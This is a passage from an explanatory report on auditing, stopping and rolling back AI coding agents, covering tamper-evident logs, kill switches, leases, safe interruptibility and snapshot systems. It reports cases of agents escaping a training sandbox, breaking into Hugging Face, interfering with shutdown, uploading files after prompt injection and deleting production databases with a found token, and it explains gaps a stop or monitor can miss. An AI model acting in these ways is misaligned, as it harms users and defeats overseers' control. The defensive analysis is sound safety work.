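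All 13 end-to-end checks passed on real hardware on 26 October 2026. They tested, for example, whether the virtual machine lacked a network card, whether the proxy blocked a secret sent in the wrong part of a request, and whether the exported record passed verification. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, found nine flaws, and Ghosh fixed them all. The most serious could have sent a real credential to another site while a validly signed entry in the record named only the approved one.

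These were scripted checks, and each tried one representative case. Nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent instructed to get out, and Ghosh did not measure how much the recording slows a job. The software also supports only one host and doesn't yet use the extra confinement that Firecracker offers for its own process. The results are good evidence that the exits behave as designed in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence that they would hold against a determined attacker.

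### What an auditor needs from the record

Tracekit Box mainly protects the record and makes it complete at the exits. In *Auditable Agents*, from April 2026, Nian and colleagues set out five requirements for an audit whose verdict can withstand a challenge:

| Requirement | What the record must make possible | A failure in the pull-request job |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Reconstructing each relevant action | The log includes the upload but not which files it contained |
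| Lifecycle coverage | Placing actions among the retries, approvals and handovers around them | The log omits a failed install and the agent's switch to another download site |
| Policy checkability | Deciding mechanically whether the run followed a rule | The log has no field for approvals, so nobody can check a rule that requires one |
| Responsibility attribution | Tracing an action back to whoever set it off | The log names the tool that opened the pull request but not the user or agent behind it |
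| Evidence integrity | Detecting later changes | An administrator can edit the log unnoticed |

The first requirement has two measures, because a log can mention every action and still be useless. Let S be the set of relevant actions and C the subset with at least some information in the log:

coverage = |C| / |S|
fidelity = the average, over the actions in C, of (needed fields recovered / fields needed)

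Suppose a job has ten relevant actions and an auditor needs five fields for each. A log that records all ten actions but gives only one of those fields, the tool's name, has 100 per cent coverage and 20 per cent fidelity. An auditor can check fidelity fairly easily by reading the log. Coverage is harder to check because S, the set of relevant actions, includes any that the log missed. To check it, an auditor needs either a second source of information or a sandbox that forces every relevant action through the recorder.

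Keeping good records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a firewall that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained log entries. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. In the same evaluation, it blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. However, it reliably identifies only the immediate caller, not the whole chain of delegation. It also records only tool calls, so the install script's connection would be missing from its log.

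### What 617 findings can support

Nian and colleagues used a scan of six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to assess how ready existing agents are for an audit. The scanner produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, the problem was a tool that accepted unchecked input from the model.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that applies 57 rules to an agent's code and configuration without running it. Its warnings are called findings, and some are false. On the paper's own benchmark, the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised 6 false alarms, so 87 per cent of its warnings were correct. But the benchmark has only 22 code samples, and the scanner doesn't follow data from one function into another, which makes it harder to tell whether a suspicious input has already been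 checked.

Scanners can give much worse results on large projects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested a different scanner, ClawAudit, on the agent OpenClaw. They used 217 disclosed flaws that ClawAudit's developers had not used to write its rules. For 67 or 75 per cent of these flaws, depending on the analysis engine, ClawAudit raised a warning in a file that the fix later changed. On OpenClaw's current code, it raised more than 3,000 warnings with each engine. The researchers checked 50 of these by hand, and only 6 were correct.

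If 87 per cent of the 617 findings in the six projects were correct, about 537 would be real flaws. At ClawAudit's 12 per cent, about 74 would be. Neither rate comes from those six projects, and the ClawAudit sample was small and spread across the scanner's rules instead of matching how often each rule fired. The two figures only illustrate how widely the number of real flaws could vary for the same raw count. A count that includes false alarms can be too high as well as too low, although Nian and colleagues call their scan a lower bound.

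Nian and colleagues argue that a system must be secure before it can be audited, since one that doesn't validate its tools' inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. This worry is reasonable when the agent's own software keeps the log. It applies much less when the recorder runs outside the agent's virtual machine, as in Tracekit Box, which treats everything inside as hostile and still records what passes through the machine's exits.

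The scan gives a reason to review these projects' code and to be wary of the logs they keep about themselves. It can't show what share of a deployed agent's actions goes unrecorded, because the scanner never observes a run. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from tools they developed, and that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

### Activity that security software cannot inspect

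Many companies use endpoint detection and response software to monitor programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When such companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine that confines Claude also keeps the security software out, so Cowork appears to that software as one opaque process.

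Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. With the stronger boundary, a company that could once monitor the agent's programs with its own tools depends on whatever the sandbox's supplier decides to record. Measurements of speed and memory don't capture this drawback. With a weaker sandbox, such as Claude Code's restrictions on ordinary processes, the company's software can probably still observe the commands as they run.

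### When a log looks normal

A log can be complete, accurate and intact and still not reveal an attack. Anthropic warns that once a malicious tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. In one case reported to the company, hidden instructions in a file led Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The proxy allowed the connection because Cowork needs that service to function, so the upload would have looked like routine traffic in a list of destinations.

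Anthropic concludes that there is no signal to find afterwards, so it prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model. This may be too pessimistic for a log that also keeps the model's messages, because they would still contain the malicious text. But an auditor would first need a reason to examine that run. Keeping every message also means keeping any private data the agent handled, and Nian and colleagues note that detailed records can conflict with data minimisation rules, such as those in EU data protection law.

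Somebody also has to read the log and act on it. In Ghosh's demonstration, the signer's default rules flagged all 39 connections, including those for ordinary package installs, so the flags couldn't help a reader pick out the harmful one. Nian and colleagues measure the time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it, which doesn't include the further time until a person looks. A stolen token keeps working in the meantime, however well the signer has protected the log entry.

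### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes the logs must serve: identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, supporting monitoring after the system reaches the market, and monitoring the system in operation.

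According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists existing EU laws on product safety. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on whether it is an agent. An agent that fixes tests and opens pull requests would probably fall outside both annexes, but the same model would probably fall under Annex III if an employer used it to rank job candidates.

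Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or witnesses. On its own, it seems to permit a log that the system's operator can edit, although other parts of the Act may require more.

People also disagree about what the log has to contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or ineffective oversight. For instance, a log might record that a manager approved an agent's ranking of candidates, but not whether the manager had seen the reasons for it. This is one reading of the law, and regulators will not have to enforce Article 12 before December 2027.

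## Can an agent be stopped at any moment?

Suppose somebody reading the log while the pull-request job is running notices the connection to an unfamiliar server and wants to stop everything. Typing "stop" into the chat relies on the model to obey, and it has no effect on a script that is already running. A reliable stop has to act on the software and hardware around the model, and it takes several steps.

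### The stop sequence

The harness first cancels the call to the model by closing the connection and ignoring any output that still arrives. This works without the model's cooperation if the harness runs where the agent's code can't interfere with it. The agent can no longer propose actions, but the install script keeps running because it doesn't depend on the model once started.

Next, the owner stops the script and every process descended from it. On Linux, a program can ignore the usual signal to exit, but it can't ignore the stronger signal, SIGKILL. An owner who kills processes one by one can still miss one that has just started. Linux control groups avoid this problem because the kernel adds every new process to its parent's group, and code without special privileges can't leave. The owner can freeze the whole group, which keeps the programs' memory for inspection, or kill it, which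 loses that memory. Even SIGKILL isn't guaranteed to end a process within a fixed time, because a process waiting inside the kernel for a disk may not end until the wait does.

The owner can also pause the agent's virtual machine, if it has one. The hypervisor stops giving the virtual machine processor time, so everything inside stops, including the guest kernel. This works even if the agent has taken control of the guest kernel, in which case a command to kill a process could fail. Programs outside the virtual machine keep running. Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's agent loop and local tool servers to the host, so pausing the virtual machine stops neither of them, and a tool server could still finish a change to a local database.

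The next step is to close the network. The proxy has to drop existing connections as well as refuse new ones, because a long upload may use a connection that opened before the stop.

The last step is to revoke the agent's credentials, the only step that affects a stolen copy of a token. Each Cowork session has its own limited token, so revoking it cuts off the agent without cutting off the user. Revocation can take effect late, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry date and will accept a revoked token until it expires.

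Each of these steps can be taken without waiting for the one before. In an emergency, it seems best to close the network first, because effects outside the sandbox are the hardest to reverse, and then to freeze or pause the agent rather than kill it, to preserve the evidence.

### What keeps running

Suppose that before the stop, the agent had uploaded its changes to GitHub, and that the project's settings start a test run on GitHub's servers after every upload. That run continues, because it uses GitHub's machines and its own credentials. Several other things can also outlast a complete stop of the sandbox:

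| Still active | Why the stop misses it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| A remote job, such as the test run | It runs on somebody else's machine | Cancel it through that service |
| A scheduled task on the host or a remote service | It may not have started yet | Find the schedule and delete it |
| Another agent that received part of the work | It has its own model calls and perhaps its own sandbox | Repeat the whole sequence for that agent |
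| A request already sent | The service may have accepted it | Ask the service what happened |

An owner can cancel only the jobs and schedules they know about, so stopping an agent depends on good records. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, recommends that before deploying an agent, companies require evidence that shutdown and credential revocation work, and that they repeat the relevant tests whenever the agent's model, tools or permissions change materially. Karliner's company has a commercial interest in this advice, but a rehearsal is an easy way to discover that a remote job is missing from the records.

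### Half-finished work

Stopping a program partway through a task can leave the system in a worse state than if the task had never started or had finished. The stop may leave an upgrade half finished, or it may block later work. For example, if the owner kills Git while it is recording a change, Git can leave behind a lock file that blocks later Git commands until somebody deletes it. Restoring a snapshot may repair the files, but that is a separate step from stopping the program.

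Designers can reduce the damage by choosing safe points, moments between steps when the files are consistent. A script that converts 10,000 records could check after each one whether the owner has asked it to stop. It would then have at most one record left to finish, but this works only if the script makes the check. Many systems therefore combine a stop request with a deadline. Kubernetes, for example, signals a container's main program to exit, waits 30 seconds by default so that it can finish cleanly, and then kills whatever remains. An owner who suspects an attack should skip the wait, because it gives a harmful program 30 more seconds to run.

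Another method is to make a step atomic, meaning that it takes effect completely or not at all. An installer can build the new version in a separate folder while the project keeps using the old one, then switch between them by changing a single link. A stop at any point leaves the project using either the old version or the complete new one. Databases do the same with transactions, which group several changes and discard all of them if the group doesn't finish.

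Atomic steps work within one system. Uploading the changes and opening the pull request are separate operations on GitHub, so the agent can still be stopped between them, however carefully GitHub built each one.

### Requests in flight

Stopping an agent can also leave the owner unsure what has happened. Suppose the agent sends GitHub a request to open the pull request, and the owner closes the network before a reply arrives. The owner can't tell from inside the sandbox whether GitHub never received the request, or opened the pull request and the reply got lost.

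Adding more confirmations doesn't remove the doubt. If GitHub waited for the agent to confirm the reply before acting, that confirmation could get lost too, and GitHub would have no way to tell whether the agent had received the reply. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that can coordinate an attack only through messengers who may be captured. No fixed number of messages over an unreliable connection can make both sides certain.

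The owner can reconnect from a trusted machine and check whether the request went through. That works well for a pull request, which is visible on GitHub, but less well for a service that doesn't let customers look up past requests. Sending the request again is risky if the first one may have succeeded. GitHub refuses a second open pull request for the same pair of branches, but it would accept a duplicate comment, and a simple payment service might charge the customer twice.

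A harness can at least show which requests have uncertain outcomes by logging each request before sending it and the result afterwards. After a stop, any request without a logged result goes on a list for somebody to check. An agent is interruptible only if stopping it leaves a known state, and for outside services this list may be the closest an owner can get at the moment of the stop.

### Permission that lapses

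Every step so far works only if an order reaches its target, and a broken connection can prevent that. A lease is permission that expires at a fixed time unless a service renews it, so a lost connection leads to a stop. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. The egress proxy could pass an agent's traffic only while the agent's lease is valid. The owner would then stop the agent by telling the service to refuse the next renewal.

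If a lease lasts L seconds and the clocks differ by at most ε seconds, the traffic stops no later than L + ε seconds after the last renewal. A failure of the renewing service can also stop agents. If leases last 60 seconds and the proxy renews each one every 20 seconds, every lease has at least 40 seconds left when an outage begins. An outage shorter than that does no harm if the proxy keeps retrying, but a longer one stops every agent, including those that were working properly. Shorter leases allow faster stops, but they need more renewals and make brief outages more disruptive. A designer could let agents continue whenever the service is down, but then anyone who disabled the service could prevent a stop.

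A proxy outside the virtual machine should check whether a lease is valid, not the agent's own software. A virtual machine that pauses for five minutes may resume as though no time had passed, and programs inside it may treat an expired lease as current. The proxy's clock keeps running during the pause, so the proxy will refuse the traffic.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a stop system that works similarly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central service for tracking and stopping jobs that use models across the company's research infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number and sends it with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room before responding. Once someone marks a job as stopped, the engine refuses its requests.

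This can take up to 35 seconds because a caching layer stores recent approvals to handle the volume of requests, so each stored approval acts much like a short lease. If Control Room itself fails, the engines deny all requests, so an outage would halt every research job that needs a model. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero, which would presumably require either not storing approvals or being able to cancel them instantly.

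The check doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers write separately and change often. But according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), that code keeps running after the stop. Control Room therefore carries out only the first step of the stop sequence. A script that no longer needed the model would continue until something else stopped it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed independent tests or how often it has used the system.

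### What delay costs

A stop mechanism can be fast and still come too late. As an illustration, suppose 50 agents each make 2 calls a second. A monitor notices a problem after 30 seconds, and the stop takes 1 more second:

50 × 2 × (30 + 1) = 3,100 calls

Halving the time the stop takes would prevent 50 of these calls. Halving the time it takes to notice would prevent 1,500.

Deciding whether to stop an agent can take even longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system paged researchers and security engineers that September, and they paused the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In 30 minutes, the 50 agents in the illustration would make 180,000 calls. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds up to roughly 20 per cent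 of the computing used to run the monitored models.

In one real case, stopping an agent took longer than 30 minutes. When OpenAI's research agent reached an outside chatbot from its training sandbox in September 2026, the monitor detected it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the failure led to confusion over whether the run should have stopped at all. Control Room would help carry out the shutdown in such a case, but its 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, so it wouldn't shorten the time people spend deciding whether to give one.

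Automating the decision would remove that wait. The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems* reports that OpenAI described this work in a letter to two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. They had asked about its safeguards after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI plans for monitors to respond in tiers according to severity, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. However, a false alarm can then destroy hours of legitimate work.

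A monitor can reasonably pause an agent on weaker evidence than killing it would require, because a mistaken pause wastes only some time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole session, since a series of actions can get round a restriction even if each one looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

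### People who step in

Users also stop agents themselves. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent mid-task more often. They seem to let it work and step in when it goes off track. Anthropic warns that this requires users with enough technical knowledge and attention to notice a problem, and that it is much less likely to work when one person supervises many agents. The data don't show how many interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

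Some sandboxes let a person take over the work as well as stop it. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud in which an agent and a person can control the same live session. The agent sends commands through a programming interface, while the person sees the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. The result of a click appears in about 117 milliseconds, so the person can work almost as if at the machine.

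In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlling a web browser, human help raised the success rate from 27 to 97 per cent when floating advertisements covered the text, and from 64 to 95 per cent on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. A person also typed passwords that the agent wasn't allowed to have. However, the paper's list of contributions describes the evaluation as "with hypothetical data", so these figures need independent confirmation.

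The test also measured help that the agent had requested. An agent that is about to delete the wrong folder usually hasn't detected its mistake, so an operator would have to notice it without being asked for help. Taking control of the mouse may not stop the agent if its programming interface stays open. Ending an AgentBay session stops everything inside it because the service destroys the session's virtual machine, but this also destroys any evidence that nobody has copied out.

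### Systems that learn from interruptions

Even if an operator can halt a learning system today, halting it repeatedly may teach it to avoid the circumstances in which people halt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours actions that lead to more reward.

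In one example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it loses reward. The robot may then learn to stay inside, although the person only wanted to keep it out of the rain.

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the system's own policy π, its rule for choosing actions, with the operator's policy π_INT. In state s at time t, the system chooses action a with probability:

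θ_t I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a|s)

Here I(s), which is between 0 and 1, marks the states that call for an interruption, and θ_t is the probability that such an interruption takes effect. The system is safely interruptible if π still approaches the policy that would be best without any interruptions. It then doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether this happens depends on how the system learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. If the action produces a reward r and leads to state s′, each method moves its estimate towards a target, in which γ gives later rewards less weight:

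Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′
Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

In an invented example with no immediate reward and γ = 1, the robot's best action once outside is worth 10, a forced return is worth 2, and staying indoors is worth 7. If a person interrupts half the time, Q-learning still values going outside at 10, because its target uses the best available action even when the person forces another. Sarsa values going outside at 6, the average of 10 and 2, so the robot stays indoors.

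Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under their assumptions, Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible if its learning target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the system always knows its current state, and that it can reach every state from every other. Interruptions may depend only on the current state, and the system must keep trying every action in every state forever. Interruptions can become almost certain over time, but slowly enough that the system still learns what would have happened without them. The result applies to the policy that the system eventually reaches, so the system may still resist interruption before then. Orseau and Armstrong left open the problem of scheduled interruptions,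 where a system that knows about an interruption in advance should bring its work to a safe point without trying to prevent the interruption.

Language-model agents don't meet these conditions, so the theorem gives their owners no guarantee. In some experiments, language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. If the mechanism is kept outside the sandbox, stopping the agent doesn't depend on how the model learned, but an agent inclined to avoid being stopped could still start a remote job beforehand.

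### The stop function in EU law

Some legal powers work through the company that supplies a model. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security make a company switch off a model after certain incidents. The bill was still in committee in September 2026. Either kind of order would depend on the company having a working stop mechanism.

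Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing a system in use, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state". The article covers the same systems as the logging duty, from the same dates.

The article sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't define a safe state. Suppose an agent that ranks job applicants has also started sending rejection emails, and the overseer presses the stop button after it has sent 40 of 100. The program may halt at once with its files in order, but 40 applicants have already received a decision the overseer may have wanted to prevent.

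## What can be rolled back after an agent has acted?

Stopping the pull-request job can leave a half-finished upgrade in the project's files and some of the new code in a test server's memory. Restoring the sandbox to an earlier state can repair both. The owner has to deal separately with any tokens the agent received and any cloud machines it started.

### Ways to restore a sandbox

The simplest method is to delete the sandbox and start again from a clean image. This removes every change inside it, so the agent has to repeat any useful work. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar method that restores the original files, restarts the agent and reruns its earlier commands. This took 14.2 seconds on average.

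A copy-on-write snapshot preserves files without copying them. The file system makes the current files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top. When the agent changes a file, the new version goes into that layer, and programs read it instead of the old one. To restore the snapshot, the file system discards the layer. Taking the snapshot is almost instant even for a large project, and the storage it needs grows only with later changes.

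A process checkpoint saves a running program, including its memory, open files and place in the code. CRIU, the usual Linux tool for this, writes the information to disk and can later rebuild the process from it.

A whole-machine snapshot saves a virtual machine's memory and disk together, including the guest kernel. E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, pauses the machine briefly to take one. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an owner can start several new sandboxes from the same E2B snapshot.

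### When files and memory disagree

Suppose the agent upgrades a package from version 1 to version 2 and starts a test server, which loads the package into memory. The tests fail, so the owner restores the earlier files. The project folder now contains version 1, but the server is still running version 2. If the agent tests its next change on that server, it will be testing code that is no longer in the project. The server may also save its settings when it exits and overwrite a file the owner has restored.

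Restoring only the memory causes the opposite problem. The server runs version 1 while the folder contains version 2, and the server may crash when it tries to open a file that version 2 removed.

The model's conversation can also be out of date, because after a rollback it still records that the agent installed version 2. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the conversation but adds a description of the restored state and of what happened the last time the agent continued from it, so the agent can avoid repeating a failed attempt. This works well after an honest mistake, but after a prompt injection the conversation still contains the attacker's text, so it is safer to start a new one.

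### DeltaBox

DeltaBox, a system by Dong and colleagues, restores files and memory together and saves only what has changed. In their tests, one step of a coding agent's work changed on average 12.2 per cent of the process's memory and about 0.005 per cent of the file data, so a full copy would consist mostly of unchanged data.

DeltaBox takes a checkpoint between actions, when the agent's process is idle:

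1. It freezes the current writable file layer and adds an empty one. Linux's standard layered file system can't do this while programs have files open, so Dong and colleagues extended it.
2. The agent's process makes a copy of itself, which DeltaBox keeps frozen. The copy is cheap because the two processes share memory until one of them changes it.
3. In the background, CRIU writes the changed memory to disk, in case DeltaBox later has to remove the frozen copy to save space.

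To roll back, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches to the saved file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. If other processes, such as the test server, were running at the checkpoint, it uses the CRIU image instead.

A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, and the agent doesn't have to wait for it because it happens while the model is responding. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds from a frozen copy, or 9.29 from disk if DeltaBox has removed the copy. Dong and colleagues compared these times with other methods on recorded runs in which an agent tried several ways to fix a bug, returning to earlier states about 28 times per run. CubeSandbox and E2B both save whole virtual machines:

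| Method | Average time to save (milliseconds) | Average time to restore (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate file copies and CRIU checkpoints | 568 | 610 |
| Firecracker's incremental snapshots | 648 | 2,568 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |

File-system snapshots, such as those of the Linux file system Btrfs, typically take 10 to 100 milliseconds to save and up to a second to restore, but they leave out memory. Over whole runs, DeltaBox added 1 to 2 per cent to the time taken by the model and the agent's actions, E2B added 64 to 86 per cent, and CubeSandbox added 74 to 104 per cent.

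DeltaBox is fast partly because it restores only processes and project files, inside a virtual machine that keeps running. The guest kernel and any files outside the project stay as they are, so if the install script has added a line to a start-up file elsewhere in the machine, that line survives the rollback. The program that performs the rollback also runs inside the machine, so code that had taken over the guest kernel could presumably interfere with it. DeltaBox suits an agent that is exploring alternatives, but if the owner suspects an attack, a whole-machine snapshot managed from the host is the better choice, since a half-second wait hardly matters then.

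### Planarian

Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, combines CRIU with copy-on-write file snapshots in an ordinary container. It can also offset some changes to a remote database. CRIU can skip memory that hasn't changed since the last checkpoint, but Linux marks all of a restored process's memory as changed, so the first checkpoint after a restore normally has to be a full one. Planarian clears those marks before the process resumes, which made the first checkpoint after a rollback 11 times faster with 8 gigabytes of memory in use.

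The researchers recorded agents' tool calls and replayed them with a snapshot after each call. They compared Planarian with full snapshots and with no snapshots at all:

| Workload | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 50 tasks on a remote database | 3 per cent | Not tested |

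On the build tasks, saving and restoring full snapshots took about 24 times as long as using Planarian, too long to fit within the time the model took to respond. In a separate test, an agent searched through alternative solutions to the nine administration tasks. Full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's, but made the whole run only 9 per cent slower because most of the saving happened during the two model responses in each step.

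### The transactional sandbox

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) treats each command like a database transaction. The sandbox has a list of safe commands, which it runs directly, and a list of destructive commands, which it blocks. Before running any other command, it copies the project folder. It restores the copy if the command reports an error and deletes it if the command reports success.

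The paper reports that the sandbox blocked every destructive command and rolled back every failure, at a cost of 14.5 per cent in extra time. However, its own measurements imply a higher cost. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it:

(6.51 − 4.69) / 4.69 ≈ 39 per cent

The 100 per cent results come from 20 attempts of each kind, spread over only ten scenarios. Even if the attempts were independent, 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. The blocking test used commands already on the list, so it didn't test how the list handles disguised commands. The fragile lists that Rashidi cites suggest that many disguised commands would get through.

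A more basic weakness is that the sandbox relies on the command to report its own failure. If an install script installs the package correctly but also plants a harmful file, it reports success. The sandbox then keeps the harmful file and deletes the copy it could have restored to remove it.

### When a snapshot after every action is affordable

The cost depends on how long a snapshot takes compared with the rest of a step. Let s be the time to save a snapshot, m the time the model takes to respond and a the time the action takes. The share of time added is:

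s / (m + a), if the agent waits for the snapshot
max(0, s − m) / (m + a), if the snapshot runs while the model responds

As an illustration, take a slow step, with a 10-second response and a 2-second action, and a fast step, with a 1-second response and a half-second action. The times to save a snapshot come from the tests above, on different machines:

| Method | Slow step, agent waits | Fast step, agent waits | Fast step, snapshot runs during the response |
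|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's copy of a 250-megabyte folder (1.82 seconds) | 15 per cent | 121 per cent | 55 per cent |
| E2B (1.07 seconds) | 9 per cent | 71 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Firecracker (0.65 seconds) | 5 per cent | 43 per cent | None |
| DeltaBox (0.01 seconds) | 0.1 per cent | 0.7 per cent | None |

For the slow step, all four would fit within the time the model takes to respond. A snapshot after every action is therefore practical if the system saves only changes, or if the model responds slowly enough for a fuller copy to finish in the meantime. It adds noticeable delay when a fast model works with programs that use a lot of memory.

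Taking the snapshot while the model responds works best when the harness runs outside the sandbox. In Dong and colleagues' tests the agent ran inside, so pausing an E2B machine paused the agent too. This overlap also doesn't help when an agent makes several calls without a model response between them, which accounts for part of Planarian's 3 per cent on the database tasks.

An owner can save more by skipping snapshots after commands that only read files. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, 77 per cent of checkpoints followed such commands. Memory can still run short. Keeping a frozen process for every checkpoint multiplied memory use by 4.7 within 28 checkpoints.

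### Leftover resources

Deleting a virtual machine removes its processes and temporary files, but not its snapshots. E2B's snapshots remain by default until somebody deletes them. A snapshot of memory contains any password or token that a program had loaded at the time, so revoking the credential is safer than trying to find every copy.

Cloud resources have to be cleaned up separately. In Yan's example, an agent starts a machine on Amazon's cloud and then fails a later check. Restoring the local files leaves the machine running, and the owner keeps paying for it until somebody tells Amazon to terminate it.

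The rollback can also make that machine harder to find. Tools such as Terraform keep a file that lists the cloud resources they manage. If the owner restores an older version of this file, the new machine disappears from the list. An outdated list can also lead to data loss. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a coding agent at DataTalks.Club that used an outdated Terraform file in February 2026 and deleted the production database along with its automatic snapshots. The owner should therefore keep the list of resources outside the sandbox. Labelling each resource with an expiry date and the job that created it lets a separate program remove whatever the job leaves behind.

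### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A short-lived token limits the damage from a theft the owner never notices. GitHub's installation tokens, for example, expire after an hour. But an hour is a long time for an agent, which may need access to a file for only two or three steps.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, calls access that remains after its purpose has ended "lingering authority". The paper's system, PORTICO, ties each temporary permission to an event instead of a clock. In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to a program. At first it can use only one source file, its tests and the test command. Then:

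1. The agent finds that the change also affects a second file and asks for access to it.
2. PORTICO checks the request against rules written before the job began. If a rule allows it, PORTICO gives the agent a temporary reference to the file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through that reference.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the reference.
5. If the agent tries to use the reference again, PORTICO refuses.

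PORTICO itself starts the tests and receives the result. The model can't extend or end a permission by claiming that the work is finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed the tasks equally well. PORTICO blocked all ten later attempts to reuse a permission and, in a separate test, all six late writes to files. The other version allowed all of them. Because the two versions differed only in whether they cancelled permissions, these results confirm that the mechanism works but don't show how often a lingering permission causes harm in practice.

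The guarantee covers only actions that pass through PORTICO and that its catalogue of tools describes correctly, so it doesn't extend to code that a permitted test command starts. A write that PORTICO has already approved can still finish after its permission is cancelled, unless the system checks the permission again immediately before the write. Cancelling access to a file doesn't remove its contents from the model's conversation.

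The list of valid permissions must also stay outside the sandbox's snapshots. Otherwise, restoring a snapshot from before a permission was cancelled would bring that permission back.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem during a test task. According to Kaya and colleagues, it found a token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that the backups were on the same volume, and that the cloud provider, Railway, let one request delete everything without confirmation. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine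 seconds*.

Railway eventually recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions. DataTalks.Club got its database back after a day from a copy Amazon held internally. In both cases, the agent's credentials didn't give it access to the surviving copy.

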